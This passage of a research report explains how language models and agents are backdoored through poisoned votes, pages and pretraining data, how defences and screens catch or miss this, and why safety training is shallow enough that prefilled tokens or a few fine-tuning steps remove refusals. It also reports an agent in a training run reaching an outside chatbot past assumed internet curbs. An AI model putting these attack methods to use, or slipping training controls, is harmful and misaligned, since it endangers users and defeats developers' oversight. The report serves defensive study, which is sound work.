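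The attacker in these experiments also knew how the agent read pages and which commands its software would accept. Boisvert and colleagues consider this realistic, because developers of agent frameworks publish such details, and the attacker needed no access to the model's weights or the training run. A private agent with unusual tools would be harder to target. The researchers had also let their web agent send requests to outside services. The original version could not do this, and the leak depended on it. They argue that an agent without this ability could still do harm in other ways, such as deleting data or emailing it through an approved connection.

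The traces came from simulated shops and sites and involved no real customers. The experiments show that automatic quality checks can miss a teacher's mistake and that the student can then learn to repeat it. They don't show how often anyone could cause this on the open web, where a planted page is one of millions the teacher could visit. In separate tests, Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors planted by direct poisoning largely survived further training on clean data.

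A developer can reduce the risk by keeping agents away from live pages during training, but a training environment can be less sealed than its developer believes. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot, although the company had assumed in its safety case that the agent had no live internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI's agents now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. An attacker can't add anything to a stored copy, and the developer has time to inspect it, but it will still include any text the attacker planted before the page was copied.

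## Limiting what one outsider can change

An attack through interaction must meet four conditions, from reaching the model to being reinforced in training, and a developer can try to prevent any of them. The developer can also test the trained model and return to an older version if something is wrong. No single defence covers every route. Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks from different stages of tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely works against attacks from another.

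### Keeping hostile content out

A developer can restrict training to sources it trusts, such as inspected copies of web pages, tools it runs itself and tasks its own staff wrote. This suits agents because the developer chooses where they train. However, the developer must be able to recognise a safe source, and an attacker who gets text into a trusted page still succeeds.

The approach can't protect a chatbot that learns from votes, because the model has to read its users' prompts. The developer could count only paying customers' votes, but the model would then learn the tastes of a narrower group, and an attacker could still buy a subscription.

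### Recording where each example came from

Provenance tracking stores each training example with its source: the account that voted, the page or tool that an agent read, and the version of the model that wrote the reply. It lets a developer who finds one poisoned example look for others from the same source, though it doesn't stop any attack by itself. Suppose one account supplied all 60 poisoned records about the cooking assistant's olive oil. A reviewer who spots three of them can trace the account and delete the other 57. If 60 accounts had supplied one record each, tracing those three would not lead the reviewer to the rest.

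A related problem is checking whether the trainer used the data it declared. In *PoTS* (2025), a verifier checks individual training steps to catch a trainer who secretly adds poisoned examples to a batch. This could protect a dishonest trainer's customers, but it doesn't help an honest developer whose users lie, because the users' false votes are part of the declared data.

### Screening the records

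Screening works only if poisoned records look different from honest ones. The guardrail models in the agent experiments mostly failed to distinguish them, and simpler filters can fail too. Wu and colleagues tested two such filters on the poisoned examples from their benchmark attack, allowing each to flag at most 5% of clean examples. The filter for high perplexity caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in a set of general-knowledge questions and none of those with a trigger based on meaning. The poisoned prompts were more predictable than the clean ones.

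Filtering out examples with high training loss also caught very few of the poisoned ones. After two passes of training, the poisoned examples almost always had a lower loss than the clean ones, so dropping the examples with the lowest loss would have removed nearly all of the poisoned ones. But dropping those with the highest loss had worked in Wan and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to drop the examples with the highest loss or the lowest.

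For preference labels, a developer can estimate how each one affects the reward model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, approximate how the loss on a trusted validation set would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$I(d_i)=-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss for the example, ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A positive value means the example makes the reward model worse on the validation set.

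The researchers took 15,000 comparisons and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor long answers or, in a second test, 4.17% to favor flattering ones. Their method found the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or several outlier detectors did. They also applied it to the original dataset, where human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. That is useful for choosing which pairs to review, but deleting every flagged pair would discard about as many good labels as bad ones. (The other 53 don't give a false-alarm rate, which would be the share of all correct labels that the method flags.)

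The validation set has to target the suspected fault. The set for length bias consisted of 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was concise, and the set for flattery consisted of 171 pairs in which the better answer was objective. This method would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because no validation example would contain the trigger and the poisoned pairs would hardly affect the validation loss.

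Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences against their backdoor for angry requests, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of its preference data poisoned. The attack succeeded 79.5% of the time without a defence and between 69.7% and 76.4% with five of the six. The best defence averaged the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model, which reduced the success rate to 53.7%.

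They also asked GPT-5.2 to find 50 poisoned examples among 450 clean ones. It caught more poison and raised fewer false alarms as they told it more about the attack, but a real developer wouldn't have that information. The test set was also 10% poison, which makes any detector look more reliable than it would on a dataset with less poison. Suppose a detector catches all the poison and wrongly flags 5% of clean examples. In this test set, 69% of its flags would be correct, but in a dataset with 0.1% poison, only 2% would be.

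Attackers can also use a tool that screens preference data. Shi and colleagues used safety features to guide their label flips, and dropping the pairs that those features ranked lowest improved a reward model's safety score.

Some attacks leave more specific evidence. When Hillel and colleagues used votes to plant false headlines, the model copied each headline from the attacker's prompt. A developer could ignore votes on replies that repeat a long passage of the prompt, but this would also discard votes on honest requests to proofread a text or choose between two drafts. The filter would miss Hillel and colleagues' attack on code, because the model wrote the insecure program itself.

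### A training method with a built-in cap

A developer can also limit how much any vote, honest or not, can change the model. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau et al., 2026) describes BBoxER, a method that uses no gradients. It makes a small random change to the model, then uses user votes or a test set to compare the result with the best model so far. It keeps the winner and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds. The only information it takes from the data is which model won each comparison. With a fixed sequence of random numbers, 50 comparisons can therefore lead to at most 2⁵⁰ different models, however users vote.

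Let *s* be the number of independent votes in each comparison, and *m* the number that an attacker can alter each time. The probability that the attacker changes the final model is then at most

$$\frac{(2m+1)\,b}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}$$

The reason is that *m* altered votes can reverse a majority only if the honest count is within *m* votes of a tie, which allows 2*m* + 1 possible counts. Even if users are evenly split, the probability of any exact count is small and shrinks in proportion to 1/√s. Multiplying this probability by the number of possible counts gives a limit for one comparison, and multiplying that by *b* gives the limit for all of them. The limit holds even if the attacker sees every honest vote before acting.

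The published formula appears to give a result that is too small by a factor of two. The proof uses 1/√(2πs) as the upper limit on the probability of any exact count. That limit is 4.0% for 100 votes, but the chance of exactly 50 heads in 100 fair coin tosses is 8.0%. The table gives the published and doubled results for a cooking company that runs 50 comparisons with a million votes in each.

| Votes altered per comparison | Published limit | Corrected limit |
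|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 12% |
| 5 | 22% | 44% |
| 10 | 42% | 84% |
| 20 | 82% | None (above 100%) |

The corrected guarantee therefore does not cover even an attacker with 20 votes in a million. Labiad and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs about √s/b votes per comparison to have a significant effect, so quadrupling the number of voters only doubles the number of votes the attacker needs.

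The guarantee has to hold even if every comparison is close to a tie, so an attack it doesn't rule out may still fail. If 51% of users prefer one model, the attacker has to alter about 10,000 of the million votes to reverse the result. Even then, the attacker has only chosen between two randomly changed models, and neither is likely to contain a particular false claim or backdoor.

With this method, a model learns much less from the data than it could. Labiad and colleagues used it to improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points after 1,200 comparisons, compared with 7.9 points after five passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Each comparison required running the model on the whole training set, which took about 30 seconds on 16 A100 processors, or ten hours for all 1,200. The algorithm also adjusted only about 266,000 of the model's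 8 billion parameters, because such methods work poorly with many parameters.

The guarantee ruled nothing out in these experiments. With 7,473 problems and 150 comparisons, the published formula gives a limit of 208% when one result is altered in each comparison. Bringing the corrected limit below 10% would take about 13 million votes in every comparison. Labiad and colleagues proved the limit mathematically but did not test the method with a poisoning attack. They also recommend the method as an addition to gradient training, so any poison from an earlier stage would already be in the model.

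A cap on individual votes doesn't help when the majority prefers the wrong answer. If most users had preferred GPT-4o's flattery to candid replies, this method would have selected the flattering model too.

### Why small numbers of planted examples still work elsewhere

The limit is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, because they used ordinary gradient training, where planted examples don't have to outnumber honest ones about other subjects. In BBoxER, 250 votes about a trigger are counted together with a million votes about everything else.

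A comparison of two models also yields only one bit of information, whereas a gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per number contains 128 billion bits (the paper gives 256 billion). Labiad and colleagues say their results don't apply to GRPO either, because it learns from detailed rewards for individual answers.

Their guarantee is still far too weak to cover 250 altered votes in each of 50 comparisons. Getting even the published limit below 10% would take about ten billion votes per comparison.

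### Caps on accounts and attackers with many accounts

Developers can also limit an outsider's influence on gradient training by using at most a fixed number of examples from each account, or by clipping, which means shortening any gradient that exceeds a set length. Differentially private training combines clipping with random noise to hide whether any one example was in the data. Labiad and colleagues tried it on the same mathematics problems with the privacy parameter ε set to 8, and accuracy rose by 2.05 points.

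Differentially private training also limits poisoning, but at ε = 8 it gives almost no formal protection. Apart from a small additive term, δ, the guarantee allows one example to change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to e⁸, or about 3,000. For *k* examples that work together, the factor can reach e⁸ᵏ.

A limit per account does little if the attacker can easily open more accounts. Suppose an attack takes 200 poisoned votes and each account costs $2. If the company trains on at most five votes per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts, which cost $80. With a limit of one vote, the cost is $400, and if only customers with a $20 subscription can vote, it is $4,000. Under gradient training, these costs may hardly rise as the service grows, because the attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples and therefore, with a fixed limit per account, a nearly constant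 number of accounts.

The company could also apply one limit to a whole group of accounts that share a payment card or a device, or that send nearly identical prompts. This works only if the attacker's accounts are linked in one of these ways, and it also reduces the influence of honest groups such as a school class.

Group limits also conflict with privacy. Labiad and colleagues consider it an advantage that BBoxER can learn from users' votes without anyone seeing their prompts or the model's answers. But a company that collects only anonymous votes can't screen the conversations, trace a vote to its source or notice that 50 accounts are asking the same odd question.

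### Labels that are wrong on purpose

Some versions of DPO allow for mistaken labels. Two of them assume that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, whatever the prompt. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for the label as given, and L′ the loss for the opposite label. Conservative DPO mixes the two, while robust DPO subtracts one from the other:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon L',\qquad L_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

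The second formula cancels the effect of random mistakes on average. If a label is correct with probability 1 − ε, the expected value of L_rob equals the loss for the correct label.

An attacker's wrong labels aren't spread randomly across the dataset. If the attacker labels every pair that contains a trigger, ε may be 5% for the whole dataset but is 100% for those pairs. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the model towards the attacker's answer on such a pair, with ε set to 0.1 and β left out. The first column is the probability that the model's implied rewards assign to the attacker's label.

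| Current preference for the attacker's answer | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 |

Conservative DPO stops pushing the model toward the attacker's answer once the model's preference for it reaches 90%. Robust DPO's correction for random labeling errors can strengthen a backdoor. The method pushes 25% harder than ordinary DPO at the start and never stops, because it treats the attacker's false label as probably correct and compensates for mistakes that honest annotators would have made on similar pairs.

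Even when the attack uses no trigger, no formula can recover the truth from the labels alone if most of the labels on a subject are false, because honest people with the opposite opinion would have produced the same data. The developer then needs other evidence, such as comparisons labelled by people it trusts.

### Testing the model and going back

OpenAI, Cursor and researchers at Meta have described safeguards for training on user feedback. Most of these are release tests and competing rewards, which address problems that appear in ordinary use.

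A test can reveal a backdoor only if something in the test triggers it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the models were poisoned before tuning. They never showed the planted behaviour on prompts without the trigger and performed as well as clean models.

A tester can try many possible triggers to look for a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a test of six adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. No phrase produced the attacker's behaviour in more than 2% of cases in the clean adapter or in one trained on five poisoned examples, too few to create a backdoor. The highest rate for any phrase was 28% with 15 poisoned examples, 53% with 20, and 100% with 25 or 50. However, the phrases tried included the real trigger, which a developer wouldn't know. With 25 or more poisoned examples, several other phrases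 also worked, so guessing might expose a strong backdoor but miss a weak one.

Defenders can also look for unusual changes in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that caught every backdoored model in the study. It also wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all the backdoored models in that run. But with only six clean models, a test that wrongly flags 39% of clean models in general would still flag none of them about one time in 20.

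Checks can continue while the model is in use. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, had agents compare each action with their stated reasoning, then reconstruct the user's request from that reasoning and compare it with the real one. In one database test, the harmful action escaped detection in 4% of cases, whereas it escaped other defences in over 90%. The researchers call the false-alarm rate marginal. The method relies on the harmful action conflicting with the request, so it would probably miss an insecure setting in a program that the user asked for.

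If the developer discovers a problem, it can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. This requires a saved version from before the poisoning, which may be hard to identify if the backdoor went unnoticed for months. The developer also has to remove the poisoned records, or the next training run may plant the same backdoor. Alternatively, the developer can train the model further on clean data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor from poisoned instruction tuning in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted in agents largely survived clean training.

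## How durable the alignment from tuning is

A few updates on harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, but training on thousands of clean examples often fails to remove a backdoor. Whether alignment from tuning looks durable therefore depends on which behaviour a researcher tests and what they mean by "robust".

### Three kinds of robustness

A model is robust to hostile inputs if it keeps refusing harmful requests when a user tries to trick it. It is robust to further training if it still refuses after someone tunes it on new data. Its alignment is recoverable if a developer can quickly restore the refusals after the model has lost them. A model can have one of these properties without having the others.

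Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal even when its answer had begun harmfully. When an attacker wrote the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content in 51.5% of cases and the retrained model in 2.9%. The retrained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though in several cases less so than the original.

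They also found a fine-tuning method that preserves the refusals a model already has. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the original model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of harmful requests with this method, compared with 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. But nothing in the method should make the model better at resisting an attacker who writes the start of its answer.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that models that had lost their safe behaviour through later fine-tuning regained it faster than they had first learned it. However, fast recovery only helps a developer who has noticed the damage.

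### The argument that safety training is shallow

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Their case has four steps:

1. Aligned models refuse in the same few words. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".
2. A base model can complete a refusal without any safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".
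3. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the opening words. The researchers compared the next-token probabilities of aligned and base models over the course of harmful answers, and found by far the largest differences at the first few tokens.
4. Past the opening, an aligned model therefore behaves much like its base model. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

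The probability of a whole harmful answer *h* is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer 70% of the time and finishes 90% of those it starts, so it gives the full answer 63% of the time. If safety training cuts the rate of starting to 1% but doesn't change the rate of finishing, the model gives the full answer only 0.9% of the time. It would look very safe in ordinary tests, but an attacker who supplies the first token of the answer would still succeed 90% of the time.

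Little in training extends alignment beyond the opening of a response. Human writers don't normally write half a harmful answer and then refuse, so instruction-tuning data contain no examples of this. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never generates the harmful continuation, so the reward can't penalise it.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens have less to teach. If the base model gives each later token a probability of at least 1 − ε, the gradient of those later probabilities is smaller than

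$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where *C* limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's scores. With ε at 0.01, the limit is 0.14*C*. But the later tokens in their measurements had probabilities of only about 0.5, for which the limit is *C* and rules nothing out. The theorem helps to explain why training concentrates on the opening, but not how strongly it does so in real models.

To test whether depth matters, Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half of the time, they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also included ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows how often different attacks succeeded after this training.

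| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker writes the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence because the model was trained on very similar cases. The last two rows cover attacks it was not trained on, so the improvement there supports the claim that shallow training causes part of the weakness.

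### Later tests of the shallow view

Deeper alignment alone doesn't solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and found that the model could continue with harmful text, even after many tokens of refusing. They conclude that training should teach a model to recover at any point in an answer.

Preference tuning can also avoid shallow alignment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged training that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100 in the answer, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before deciding how to respond, and the changes from training were spread over this assessment and peaked near the decision. In both cases, the developers had to design the training to avoid shallow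 alignment.

A model that refuses weakly may still detect harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmful content in a model's internal activity became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer. The researchers could read these signs best after inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model made little use of this information in its ordinary output.

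Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network responsible for refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and traced more than 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of neurons. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small set of heads that suppressed refusals in models that reason before answering. Disabling those heads made the models refuse more often.

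These results concern refusals, so they don't show that tuning can only change a model's style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, makes the same point and notes that the evidence comes from selected models and settings. The experiments with hostile votes suggest that tuning can change more than style, since they changed which factual statements a model preferred.

### How quickly fine-tuning removes refusals

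Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the result after every second update.

| Updates | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

With 64 examples per update, the model needed fewer than four passes over the data. The first few tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and their probabilities changed the most. This fits the shallow view, since an attacker who only has to reverse the opening words doesn't need to teach the model anything new about the harmful subject.

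Harmless data can have a similar, weaker effect. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, and fine-tuning on database queries raised it to 15.4%. The same datasets hardly affected Gemma-1.1-7B, which stayed below 3%. Li and colleagues call such changes "safety alignment drift" and distinguish them from backdoors because they need no trigger. The term also covers models that start refusing harmless requests.

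The fine-tuning method that kept the rate at 4.6% works by limiting how far the opening tokens can change. It multiplies the normal update for the token at position *t* by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical. Qi and colleagues set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for all later tokens. If fine-tuning makes a token ten times as probable as before, its weight falls to 0.02 if it is one of the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.89 if it comes later. The model can therefore still learn a new task in the body of its answers.

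The constraint reduced performance only slightly in most tests. After fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it, while its scores on the other two tasks fell by less than two points. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose the constraint on its customers, but not on someone who downloads the weights.

### Do models return to their pretraining?

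Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a broader explanation for why alignment is easy to undo. They treat a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress all its data perfectly, so it fits the largest dataset best. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

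$$F\propto |D_i|\,\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here |D_i| is the size of a dataset and ΔD_KL is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that dataset. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the same disturbance damages the fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much.

This result depends on the assumption that a model fits all the datasets jointly. Developers normally train on them one after another, which gives the latest data more influence than its size suggests. The researchers name a different weakness, which is that they assumed a particular distribution for the data.

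They tested two predictions. The first is that a model should return to an earlier state more easily than it moves forward. They saved three successive versions of a model during instruction tuning and trained them on one another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, so some of the difference could be because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

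The second prediction is that a more thoroughly aligned model should lose its alignment faster when tuned further. Ji and colleagues tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but became unsafe more quickly and ended up less safe. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

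Huang and colleagues explain this rebound without treating the pretrained state as special. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force on alignment at a given token is

$$-a\,N_{+}+(1-a)\,N_{-}$$

where *a* is the probability that the answer will be aligned. *N₊* measures how narrowly aligned answers concentrate on a few next tokens, and *N₋* does the same for misaligned ones. The training data exert a separate force on top of this.

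Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned and all of these begin with the same word, so *N₊* is 1. The misaligned answers begin with ten equally likely words, so *N₋* is 0.1. The force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the aligned answers also began with ten equally likely words, the force would be only −0.08. On this account, refusals are easier to undo because most of them begin with stock phrases, and more varied safety data should make them harder to undo. Experiments with more and less varied data were consistent with this.

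The formula also applies in reverse, so a strongly misaligned model should be easy to realign. Huang and colleagues found such reversals in models trained to be safe, to be broadly misaligned, and to express positive or negative sentiment. Their results suggest that recent, narrow tuning is easy to reverse whatever its content. This is a weaker claim than saying that models resist alignment in particular.

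### Why a backdoor can outlast clean training

Backdoors can survive further training on clean data, even though recent tuning is often easy to reverse. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents to leak private data when a trigger appeared, then trained them further on up to 5,000 clean examples for the tool benchmark and a clean version of the original dataset for the web benchmark. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the tool benchmark and 100% of the time on the web benchmark. These backdoors were unusually strong because the researchers had poisoned 50% of the earlier tool data and 25% of the earlier web data.

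In a second test, the researchers took a model with a 5% poison rate and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks, rewarding it for completing them.

| Training | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

Training made the agent better at its tasks but left the backdoor unchanged. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so nothing prompted the agent to leak anything. Even if the agent had leaked something, its reward wouldn't have dropped, because the reward depended only on completing the task. Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding individual steps instead, but haven't tested this.

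Similar findings go back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that they survived safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, extends the result to backdoors planted during pretraining. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The researchers then used clean instruction tuning, DPO and GRPO to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

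The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command after all this training.

| Parameters | Trigger is a type of ordinary file path | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. The rate had been low before instruction tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, so clean tuning made the backdoor usable. These rates count the best of 32 attempts, which makes a weak backdoor look stronger. A rate of 92.7% could mean that as few as 8% of individual answers contained the command, and 10.5% could mean about one answer in 300, but models trained without the poison never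 produced the command.

The planted behaviour probably persists because training corrects only behaviour that its data bring out, which is also why a few planted examples can survive among thousands of honest ones. If the cooking company trains its poisoned assistant on new questions that never mention the small town, the assistant never recommends the olive oil in reply, so there is no mistake to correct.

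The shallow view can also explain why fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries weakened Llama's refusals. Every summary begins with a direct answer, so training on them changes how the model opens its replies, and on the shallow view, refusal depends on that opening. Almost any new data can affect refusals this way because every answer has an opening, while a backdoor with a rare trigger is less exposed because clean data may never contain the trigger.

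One of Qi and colleagues' experiments supports the view that safe behaviour can last when the training data keep bringing it out. They fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and another 100 that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The model then gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without the trigger and 90.9% of those with it. When the training data had 100 harmful examples and no refusals, the rate was 88.9% without a trigger.

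### When clean training does remove a backdoor

The explanation predicts that a planted behaviour should disappear if later training brings it out and contradicts it. As predicted, the model that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on a simulated user's replies soon dropped its learned preferences when they reversed the user's tastes.

In one DPO experiment, clean data deactivated a backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so backdoors don't always survive clean training. The reason is unclear, but the clean comparisons may have discouraged the planted behaviour in general or changed weights that the backdoor needed. A developer can't be sure whether a backdoor has survived without testing with the trigger, which the developer normally doesn't know.

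The pretraining study also tested poisoned sample conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. After clean tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 3.2% of prompts with the file-path trigger and none of those with the rare string. The researchers suggest that ordinary conversations overwrite a learned response more easily than learned knowledge of what the trigger means. However, the rate for the rare string never exceeded 1% at any training stage or model size, so the model may never have learned a usable backdoor from that trigger.

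### Whether the results apply to frontier systems

None of these persistence tests used a frontier model, and the percentages may not carry over to one. Boisvert and colleagues used only 5,000 clean tool examples, whereas Olmo 3 Think was instruction-tuned on 2.27 million examples. Results also differ between models of similar size. For example, the same harmless data weakened Llama's refusals but not Gemma's. Some of the attacks that Li and colleagues reran were weaker on recent models. The pretraining study leaves open whether poison would survive the extra stage of high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining.

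But a model's size alone is little reason to think it is safe. In the pretraining study, backdoors became stronger with every increase in size, though this may be because the larger models were better at issuing commands of any kind. The larger models that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned were no safer than the smaller ones, and the rebound that Ji and colleagues measured grew with size. Souly and colleagues' attack also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model.

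The more important unknown is the effect of much longer and more varied tuning. Such tuning would be more likely to include a common trigger, such as an ordinary file path, and more likely to disrupt a backdoor indirectly. It would do less against a rare trigger that never appears in the data.
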